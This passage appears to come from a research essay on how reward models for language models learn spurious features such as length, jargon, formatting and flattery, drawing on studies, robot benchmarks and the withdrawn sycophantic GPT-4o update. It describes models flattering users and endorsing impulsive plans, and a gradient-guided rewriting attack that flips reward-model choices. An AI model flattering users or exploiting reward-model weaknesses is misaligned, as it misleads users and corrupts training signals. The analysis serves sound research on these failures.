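In a sample of the training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. Yet people rejected jargon in about four out of five pairs when the rest of the response was held fixed. Responses with jargon seem to have won in the training data because they were better for other reasons, which would make jargon a distractor. Structured responses also won more often in the training data, but people still chose structure when it was the only difference, so it seems to have influenced the labels directly. However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the original labellers, and the two groups may have different tastes.

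A training experiment in the same paper fits this reading. The researchers added 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature in which the losing response had the feature and the winning one did not. Afterwards, the reward models disagreed with people less often about jargon (by 17 percentage points) and vagueness (by 23). The 95% intervals were wide, at 3 to 31 points for jargon and 9 to 36 for vagueness. For the other three features, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Disagreement about structure rose slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3%, as we would expect if the training removed something that people like.

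Whether a preference for lists is a fault depends on what the designer intends. If readers find lists easier to use, the reward model should favour them. This question doesn't arise in a robot benchmark, because a formula defines what is good. For text, the intended reward usually combines written principles with people's judgements, and the labels don't show which should take priority when the two conflict.

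The study's result on agreement seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, since people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time. But a language model wrote the opinions that the replies addressed, and people might react differently to a reply that praises their own opinion. The rewriting instructions also asked for agreement that was not "over the top", so stronger flattery might have put people off or won them over.

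*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider literature and finds that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. A choice between two replies shows which one a person likes better, but not whether they noticed the flattery or would still want it if they had.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable response roughly 75% to 85% of the time. On these pairs, the models' labels would have favored agreement much more strongly than people's labels. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that estimates of how much a reward depends on a feature will vary with who labels the data.

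### When length is a sign of quality

One objection to the idea of length bias is that longer answers are often better. Fein and colleagues accept much of this. They allow a reward model to consider length, but hold that extra words alone should not make it prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

The human choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* support a distinction of this kind. Responses were rewritten under instructions to make them longer and change nothing else, and people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. So people don't seem to want length for its own sake, at least when they can compare a padded answer directly with a shorter one.

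Suppose that 100 extra words usually add information worth 3 points to the reader, and that reading them takes time worth 1 point. Longer answers then gain 2 points per 100 words on average. A reward model that can't measure information well may learn to add 2 points per 100 words, which is accurate for ordinary answers. But it will also add 2 points for 100 words of padding, which give the reader no information and leave them 1 point worse off.

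In this example, extra length makes an answer slightly worse, but the reward model gives length a positive weight because longer answers tend to contain more information. This is much closer to the robot faults than the phrase "people prefer long answers" suggests, and training on pairs that vary length and information separately would help. If some labellers also skim and pick whichever answer looks more substantial, those pairs would not remove the bias this adds. A length bias in a real dataset could easily have both sources.

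But this account doesn't fully explain the reward models' results. In the sample of their training data, length had about the same correlation with the labels as it did in the rewritten pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version. The labels in the sample therefore don't seem to have favoured long answers, yet the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. The sample had only 2,500 examples, and their preference for length may come from elsewhere in the data or from the pretrained network.

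### Random errors, shared errors and different tastes

Labellers also make mistakes unrelated to any particular feature. Suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A response that leads by 1 point then wins 64% of the time instead of 73%, and one that leads by 3 points wins 77% of the time instead of 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these lower rates correspond to leads of about 0.57 and 1.22. The random flips therefore compress the scores but preserve their order.

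More data can compensate for most of this damage. For two responses of nearly equal quality, flipping 20% of the labels means we need about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect the same difference. Until we have enough data, a flexible network may fit some of the wrong labels. In the robot tests, noise did more harm when there were distractors that the network could use to fit those labels.

Errors that labellers share are harder to remove than random ones, because majority voting reduces random errors but makes shared ones more consistent. If each of five people has a 60% chance of recognising the better response, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as a possible way to improve a reward model. This should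 help with misconceptions that most labellers recognise, but make the labels worse when a misconception misleads most of them.

Agreement among labellers gives some idea of how noisy the labels are. The table in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* excludes ties and three-way splits, and counts a unanimous verdict as 100% agreement and a two-to-one split as 67%. The figures imply that all three labellers chose the same response in about 42% of the pairs that tested structure, but in only 16% of those that tested length.

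Three people guessing at random between two responses would score 75% on this measure, or slightly less if they sometimes chose "tie". Agreement on length (71.9%) and on sycophancy (74.1%) is therefore no better than chance. People tended to prefer the shorter responses overall, but they hardly agreed on individual pairs. Some of the disagreement between reward models and people on these features must therefore be noise in the human majority vote, so even a perfect model of the average reader would often differ from a majority of three.

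Readers can disagree because they want different things, even when they all label carefully. Suppose that 60% of readers always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. If each pair gets one label from a random reader, the data look the same as if every reader chose the short answer 60% of the time. In both cases, a single reward model will give short answers a bonus of 0.41. Collecting more comparisons this way won't reveal the two groups, but collecting repeated labels from the same readers would.

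Simulated labellers can imitate random errors quite well, so robot results about random noise have a reasonable chance of applying to text. Those results are less informative about shared errors and conflicting tastes, which depend on what people find persuasive or pleasant.

### The GPT-4o update and later cases

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

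With a thumbs-up, unlike a preference comparison, the user rates one response without seeing another. The user is also the person whose opinion the model has just praised or questioned, whereas crowd-workers judge someone else's conversation. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a shortage of ratings is unlikely to have been the problem.

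OpenAI's pre-release tests had the same weakness as held-out labels when the labellers share a bias. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. But those ratings were open to the same influence as the ratings used in training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well.

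This is good evidence that approval from users can push a deployed model in an unwanted direction, though it doesn't isolate the effect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

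Later reports differ on whether sycophancy has declined. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, cites OpenAI's own targeted tests, in which the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Губайловский's Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Both results can be right, since OpenAI's figures compare two models from a company that was trying to reduce sycophancy, while the Stanford study covers language models more generally.

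It can be hard to tell where a preference came from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, the reward tended to favour those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

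OpenAI has not said whether people, another model or a written rule produced those scores. The scores may have favored creature metaphors themselves, or playful writing that happened to contain many of them. Scoring the same answer with and without the goblin could separate these explanations in a way that comparing existing answers can't.

The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and some of the model's outputs went into later fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. A preference that enters through one reward signal can therefore reach a later model through its fine-tuning examples, where a check of the preference labels would miss it.

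## Input size, model capacity and pretraining

The robot reward models that Tien and colleagues trained were small networks that started from random weights and took a few dozen numbers as input. That may explain their failures, as Kirk and Krueger (2022) argue in an appendix to *Causal Confusion as an Argument Against the Scaling Hypothesis*, although they argue in the essay itself that causal confusion may also limit very large models. They think that a hard task, limited data and no pretraining are enough to explain the bad behaviour, and that it makes no sense to extrapolate from the workshop version of the robot study.

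This objection combines three differences. A language reward model has more inputs than a robot reward model, has more capacity (it can fit more complicated functions), and has learned a great deal from ordinary text before preference training. These differences could have opposing effects on whether the robot findings carry over.

### More inputs, more false cues

The robot reward models received at most 42 numbers, whereas a page of text has hundreds of words, from which a network can compute very many properties. *UNMASK* searched automatically for properties that predict the label and found that, in the safety part of RewardBench 2, every answer containing one kind of apologetic refusal had the same label. Where the search found no such cues, it may have missed some that its tests could not express.

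With more features, more of them will correlate with the labels by chance, but the largest chance correlation grows very slowly with the number of features and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If 40 features are unrelated to the labels, the largest correlation will typically be about 0.14 in 300 independent examples. With a million unrelated features and 100,000 examples, it will be only about 0.016.

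By this measure, the robot experiments were unusually prone to chance correlations. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the number of runs rose only from 40 to 324, so chance correlations between the properties of whole runs would have shrunk by a factor of less than three. This may partly explain why each extra distractor in Reacher did about the same amount of harm. That pattern probably doesn't carry over to language models, because their preference datasets contain many thousands of separate responses.

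More examples don't remove correlations that have a lasting cause. For instance, longer texts tend to contain more information, and the feeding robot usually approaches the mouth from the front.

The number of inputs also predicts the risk poorly. De Haan and colleagues made a cloned policy perform worse by adding a single input, the previous action, whereas the distractors in HalfCheetah did little harm to a reward model trained on plenty of data.

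### How easily a network can extract a feature

The two-feature calculation did not determine which of two equally predictive features a network will use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect whether a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input.

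They built artificial datasets with two hidden features, a "core" feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that predicted it no better. A random mapping turned both features into a list of 100 numbers, and the researchers could make the shortcut more available by giving it a larger scale in that list. They measured shortcut bias as how much more each trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. That classifier may also use the shortcut to some extent if the two features are correlated.

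When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more than on the more predictive feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function produced it, and the bias was larger in deeper networks trained on the same data.

The researchers also derived a rule for a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer:

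```
the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger  a × μ
```

Here a is the feature's scale in the input, and μ is how far apart it puts the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this rule, the less accurate feature outweighs the more accurate one once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this number is inexact, but it shows that a modest difference in availability can outweigh a difference in accuracy.

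Similarly, in photographs where the background was correlated with the type of bird, a network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of the birds. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same effect, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent it.

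Availability and predictivity are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns late because it learned another one first.

Availability explains some of the robot results better than the number of inputs does. It explains why a reward model relied on the colour of a cube much more when given camera images than when given named numerical inputs. In Itch Scratching, the rule for a valid scratch was highly predictive but barely available until Tien and colleagues supplied its result as a separate input.

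The same explanation is plausible for text length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that length gets too much weight because it is easier to represent with a single score than something as subtle as conciseness. A reward model could therefore rely on length more than on quality, even if length predicts preferences less well.

### Spanish code and English prose

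In pretrained language models, a feature's availability depends on what the model has already learned. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. Either language or the presence of code was enough to separate the two classes perfectly, so either could have been the intended distinction. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

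The researchers repeated this test with 37 features in 663 pairs, training on both ways of matching the features in each pair. They found that they could give every feature a single number, its strength, so that

```
preference for feature A over feature B  ≈  strength of A − strength of B
```

The researchers measured the preference in log-odds on the combinations left out of training. Each feature has a strength that works like a chess rating, so comparing two features' strengths predicts which one will win. When the researchers estimated the strengths without using one pair, they predicted the winning feature in that pair correctly 92.4% of the time.

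Features that affect the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier still sorted passages by their emotional tone even when every sentence of a passage was an outrageous lie. The same features tended to be strongest when the researchers trained a reward model on preferences in which quality varied together with style. This is worrying for preference training because it suggests that when style and honesty go together in the data, a reward model will usually learn the style rather than honesty.

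Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned classifier rely on it more. The robot reward models had no equivalent remedy, because a small network that reads joint angles can't use a description of the task, whereas a language model has already learned what "code" means. At 27 billion parameters, naming the feature worked even for lying, and all the safety-related features became stronger without being named, though most only slightly.

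The researchers also added counterexamples, labelled by the weaker feature, and found that the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. This supports the idea that a large and varied dataset can break a correlation even if exceptions are rare. In another test, they added many examples of one of the two missing combinations. The classifier then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases, but usually failed when the false cue was much stronger than the intended feature.

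When features were nearly equal in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model used. The grid-world reward models similarly depended on the random seed. An AI system ran most of these experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but they were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

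### What a reward model inherits

A reward model also inherits preferences from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, the open language models of Meta and Google. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom more, and those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships more. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma group had on average five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama group had 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

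These reward models could have differed because of their training data, so the team trained new ones from both base models with the same comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. With about 100,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another group's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but they were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

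The two-feature calculation suggests why the gap lasts. Ordinary preference data probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so they leave that part of the reward almost undetermined. The random seed or a bias toward small weights then determines it in a network trained from random weights, while the base model determines it in a pretrained network. Reward models built on the same base will therefore tend to err in the same direction, and comparing several of them would reveal less disagreement than it should.

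The team also compared the original language models directly, treating the log-ratio of their probabilities as an implied reward. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, this reward favoured "Freedom" over "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger base models don't appear to be more neutral.

A preference for love over freedom is not clearly a spurious feature, because people could reasonably want either. The tests also used very short answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words. The main lesson for spurious features is that a reward model can have a bias that did not come from the preference data. The robot experiments could hardly have shown this, because their networks started from random weights.

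### Do larger reward models rely less on length?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the most extensive evidence on scale in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. The largest robot dataset has nearly 300 times fewer comparisons.

Models of every size improved steadily with more data on tests where the worse answer is well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. On tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nothing that generalised, the 7-billion model improved on some tests but got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all of them. Capacity therefore matters for recognising correctness, which a reward model often has to use in place of style.

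Reliance on length fell with more training data and larger models. Early in training, a reward model chose the better answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose slowly. The model had quickly learned that better answers are usually longer, and most of the remaining training went to the exceptions. When the reward models picked the best of 256 responses to new prompts, those with more training picked shorter responses, and the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

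Wang and colleagues also found that the reward models' choices correlated more strongly with length than people's did, and concluded that the models relied on length too much. This evidence is weaker, because a reward model's consistent choices can make even a correct bonus for length look exaggerated, as with lists. But consistency doesn't easily explain why the correlation fell as the models grew.

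Scale did not help on tests labelled by crowd-workers or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues think one reason is that these labellers partly reward style, so a reward model that relies less on style agrees with them less. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the tests labelled by people, but more data still did not help.

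In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same preference dataset. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the smaller model scored 41.3% and the larger 49.8%. Both scored around 91% on the easy part. The smaller model therefore rated the wrong answer higher more often than not on the hard part, while the larger performed at about chance. The larger model was also trained with a higher limit on text length, which may explain some of the gain. Giving less weight to style-sensitive pairs during training raised the smaller model's accuracy to 50.0%, about as much as doubling its size did.

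These results seem to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found more shortcut bias in deeper networks, and the robot experiments, where larger networks did worse with little data. But those networks started from random weights and were trained on small datasets. A 72-billion-parameter language model has more capacity than a 7-billion-parameter one, and pretraining also gives it better representations of facts and arguments. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from pretraining, which makes the intended features more available.

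One result from *WorldPM* supports this explanation. A reward model trained only on comparisons from the mathematics site scored 83.3% on the general benchmark RewardBench, against 84.4% for one trained on questions from all the sites. A network with no other training could hardly have scored so well on other conversations, so the comparisons probably affected which of its existing features the model used.

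### The case that scale is not enough

Kirk and Krueger's argument concerns models trained to predict a fixed dataset, however large. In their example, a person wears shorts and buys ice cream when the weather is sunny, and the model sees only the shorts and the ice cream. When the person wears shorts, the chance of buying ice cream is 90% if it is sunny and 25% if it isn't. The best prediction therefore depends on how often it is sunny on those days:

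```
P(ice cream given shorts) = 0.90 × sunny share + 0.25 × (1 − sunny share)
```

The answer is 77% in a place where 80% of those days are sunny, and 38% where only 20% are. More data from both places gives a more precise average, but that average is wrong for each place. A model that uses this correlation to sell ice cream might also recommend shorts, which wouldn't help sell any. Kirk and Krueger conclude that more varied data can't solve the problem unless the model can tell which setting each example came from.

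A commenter objected that a network may infer variables it can't observe. If the records also mention sunscreen, the weather is easy to infer, and ordinary text is full of such clues. Kirk and Krueger replied that the model can't identify the right hidden variable without experimental data or labels for the settings. They seem right that it can't do so with certainty, but a good estimate is often enough for prediction, and a larger model will estimate better.

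Other commenters pointed out that pretraining text discusses causes at length. They suggested that a language model might learn science from text, as people learn most of theirs from books instead of experiments. Kirk and Krueger accepted that models could learn to talk about causes but doubted that their causal reasoning would be robust. Another reply was that false correlations are an inefficient way to compress data, so a large enough model would discard them in favour of the true causes. One commenter objected that networks often keep relying on a spurious feature even when the training data contain counterexamples.

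Results from 2026 support parts of both positions. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports that language models answered causal questions more accurately after more training on them. But the training questions were about what would happen if somebody changed a variable, with answers supplied by a simulator. This shows that scaling helps with the kind of data Kirk and Krueger considered necessary, not that it helps with observations alone. In *CausalGame* (2026), language model agents had to survive in games with hidden causal mechanisms. Giving them more computation for reasoning did not consistently help, and even the most successful runs scored zero on explaining the mechanism. This is only indirect evidence about scale, because more reasoning is not the same as a larger model.

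Even a model that can reason correctly about causes could become a reward model that relies on spurious features. Preference training rewards a network for predicting labels, so when the longer answer is better, the network gets the same credit for using length as for using whatever made the answer better. Its causal knowledge helps only if it makes the better feature easy to use. The experiment with Spanish code suggests that this doesn't happen automatically, since the model could certainly distinguish code from prose.

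The prompt supplies some of the information that was missing in the ice cream example. If labellers prefer long answers to complicated questions and short answers to simple ones, a reward model that takes the question as input can learn both preferences. But its input doesn't show whether a labeller checked the facts. Labellers who didn't check may favour confident answers more often, and a larger reward model would still learn an average over careful and careless labellers.

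### Which findings about size should hold for text

| Robot finding | Expected for text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A false cue can survive high test accuracy | Yes | Test pairs from the same source contain the same correlation, whatever the network's size |
| Each extra distractor does similar harm | No | More independent examples weaken accidental cues, and a few easily extracted ones matter most |
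| Larger networks do worse with little data | Probably not | Larger language models usually also have better pretrained features |
| Supplying a ready-made feature helps more than extra data or capacity | Partly | Pretraining supplies many such features, but it supplies style and language too |
| The random seed can decide which feature wins | Partly | The base model settles many ties in the same way each time |

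The objection to the robot results is therefore strongest where the harm came from having few runs or no prior knowledge. It is weak where the spurious feature has a lasting cause or where labellers like it. In those cases, a larger reward model may still make fewer mistakes, as the results on length suggest, but its size is no reason to expect the feature's weight to fall to zero.

Pretraining may also make the two domains more alike. A robot reward model built on a pretrained vision-language model should recognise a successful scratch more easily than a small network did. It should also inherit its base model's tendency to detect some features more easily than others, and in a camera image the easiest could well be the colour of the box instead of its size.

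## Whether the causes of a preference can be seen and varied

Tien and colleagues could sort a robot's named inputs into causal inputs and distractors, but nobody can do the same for a paragraph of text. A reader has to judge from the words whether an answer is truthful, and making it more truthful often changes its length or tone too. This matters for transfer because some of the clearest robot results came from removing named distractors or adding a named input such as "scratched".

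The robot's list shows which inputs appear in the reward formula, but other inputs may carry the same information. In Reacher, for example, the joint angles determine where the fingertip is. A network could therefore use the angles and the target's position, which both count as distractors, to calculate a causal input, the offset from fingertip to target. The experimenters' main advantage is having the formula and a simulator, which let them test any explanation by setting up a new situation and computing its true reward.

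### When do labels reveal what people would prefer?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a framework from causal inference to answer this question for text. They treat a prompt and its two responses as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the label as the outcome. Each labeller has a potential preference for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the data include only their preferences for the pairs they saw. Under three assumptions, these data are enough to estimate the unobserved preferences.

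Consistency means that the recorded label is the labeller's preference between the two answers as recorded. This would fail if a website showed an answer with proper headings to some labellers and raw formatting symbols to others, but stored the same text for both.

The framework also requires no unobserved confounding, meaning that nothing outside the data affects both the pairs people see and the responses they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that anyone who asks a niche question wants jargon. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would prevent this, but developers often collect comparisons from the users who wrote the prompts.

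The third assumption is overlap. Taken literally, it requires every possible prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of appearing in the data, which is unrealistic for text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of latent features, such as correctness, tone and length. Then only the combinations of these features have to appear, and a reward model can judge a new answer from older answers with the same features. Some combinations are still rare, such as informal answers about professional topics or short answers that are complete.

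In a robot benchmark, the designers supply the features, but a reward model for text has to learn them. It may miss a feature that affects people's preferences, or learn one that is only correlated with them. Developers can't easily check for overlap, because they would first need to know which features matter. The three assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker assumptions may be enough when the data come from several different settings.

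The framework also doesn't determine whether the designer wants a given preference. It therefore helps with distractors and with relevant features learned in the wrong form, but not with unwanted influences such as flattery.

### Truthfulness and following instructions

To test the importance of overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback that scores responses for properties such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward with a formula:

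```
reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following
```

The formula determined the labels, as in the robot benchmarks, but the reward model received only numbers that the language model Llama-3-8B had computed from the text. The team built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. They then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better.

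| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Approximate share of conflicting pairs in training | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

The last row comes from a formula in the paper that assumes normally distributed scores. Only the conflicting pairs reveal much about the relative weights of the two properties, because when one response is better in both respects, any positive weights rank the pair correctly. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the 0.6 column is close to what a developer would get by using it unchanged.

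The correlation explains only part of the gap between the two accuracy rows. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on conflicting pairs. These pairs are harder because the two properties partly cancel out. A response that is 2 points more truthful but 1 point worse at following instructions differs from the other response by only 0.25 in reward, compared with 1.25 if it is better in both respects. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs and only 1.7 on the others.

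This is the closest text counterpart to the robot benchmarks so far, and it shows the same weakness in held-out tests. The effect is much milder than in the coloured-cube tests, where accuracy fell as low as 0.053. But colour and size always varied together in the cube training data, while even the most correlated text dataset contained roughly 2,000 conflicting pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve.

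The experiment is limited as evidence about spurious features in two ways. Both properties count towards the reward, so the reward model's mistake is weighting them wrongly, not using an irrelevant feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also didn't train a policy on these reward models, so the results don't show how much harm the wrong weighting would do under optimization.

### When the labeller's aim determines the prompt

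Their other experiment uses Anthropic's public preference data to test confounding. Some labellers judged helpfulness and mostly wrote ordinary requests, while others judged harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wanted to predict what each group would prefer on the other group's prompts, so they used a version of the data to which other researchers had added synthetic labels for these cases.

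Three kinds of reward model were trained on 30,000 comparisons each, and all received the labeller's aim as an input. The base model adds the aim to the other inputs. The multihead model processes the text in the same way for both aims, then uses a separate output for each. The adversarial model contains a small network trained to predict the aim from the processed text. Training penalizes the rest of the model when the prediction is correct, which should make it discard information about the type of prompt.

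| Training pairs whose prompt matches the aim | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases. When the aim fully determined the type of prompt, all three models scored below 55%. On matching cases they scored 64.1%, 67.9% and 68.4%, so a developer who could test only matching cases would rank them in the reverse of their order on mismatched cases. The differences on mismatched cases are small, but the pattern resembles the robot experiment in which the larger network looked better on the training data but was worse in use.

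The adversarial design helped only when the data contained some mismatched cases. With 10% of them, or about 3,000 pairs, it beat the base model by 3.0 points. Without any, no design could supply the missing evidence of how someone concerned with harmlessness would judge an ordinary request.

The feeding robot that spilled its food also failed for lack of information, but in its case the reward model was missing an input, the food counts, so the natural fix is to supply them. The text models were given the labeller's aim but lacked examples, so they needed mismatched comparisons. Real preference data often have both problems, because they seldom record what the labeller was trying to judge.

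The robot test also shows that judging a behaviour can require more information than producing it. A policy trained on the true reward fed the person in 99% of runs without observing the food counts. A text reward model may similarly lack the information it needs to judge a summary when it can't see the original document.

### Gradient maps

Researchers have several tools for finding which features a trained reward model uses. For robot reward models, Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency maps, which show how steeply the score changes with each input.

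Even a gentle slope can add a lot to the score if the policy can change that input enough, as happened with the spinning arm. The slopes also describe changes that may be physically impossible, such as turning a joint without moving the fingertip.

To interpret the map, a reader also has to know what a correct one would look like. Tien and colleagues recognised the constant slope in the feeding task as an error because they knew that the true reward depends on distance. A reader without that knowledge would find a strong response to the spoon's position reassuring.

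With text, a gradient map highlights words, which are a poor substitute for named features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes an attack that uses gradients to find the five most influential positions in each response, then prompts GPT-4o to rewrite the text there without changing its meaning, repeating the process up to 15 times. On a harmlessness dataset, the attack reversed 41.0% of the choices that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model, had originally got right.

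The gradients show which words the score is sensitive to, but not which property of those words matters. In one of the paper's examples, a sober comment about drinking to relieve stress becomes a breezy one that opens with "Wow". The advice is nearly the same, but a careful human judge might also like the new version less. Some of the reversals could therefore be reasonable given the change of tone, so the paper may overstate how often the reward model was wrong.

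### Rewriting an answer twice

A more direct way to test a property is to change it and see how the score changes. A robot experimenter can swap the colours of two cubes and change nothing else. For text, researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer instead, but the model tends to change other things as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting each answer twice. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, they would have GPT-4o shorten it, then lengthen the shortened version again. They leave out the original and compare the two rewritten versions:

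```
effect = average of [score of rewrite with the property − score of rewrite without it]
```

If the rewriter always corrects typos, both versions have correct spelling, and the effect of the corrections cancels out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the same kind of double rewriting to compare people's preferences with those of reward models.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly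 gives zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typos, and the other estimates became increasingly wrong.

The team then applied the method to several leading reward models. Simply comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce an earlier model's length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalize complexity.

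This weakens the evidence from correlations between score and length, such as the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported for WebGPT. It doesn't explain away their finding that reward training made answers much longer, because a policy may lengthen its answers by including more of what the reward model does reward.

Double rewriting can also mislead, because Reber and colleagues' proof that it gives the right average relies on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives 0.5 points for a useful detail. If the rewriter includes such a detail in 60% of the long versions and 20% of the short ones, the method will estimate a length effect of 0.2 points. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether "longer" was supposed to include extra content, so the wording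 of the instruction partly defines the property.

The other assumption is that the property and the unintended changes affect the score independently. Because GPT-4o cleans up the text, the method measures the effect of a property in clean text. If a reward model gives a formal tone a higher score only when the spelling is correct, the result will overstate how much tone matters for the messy answers in the original data.

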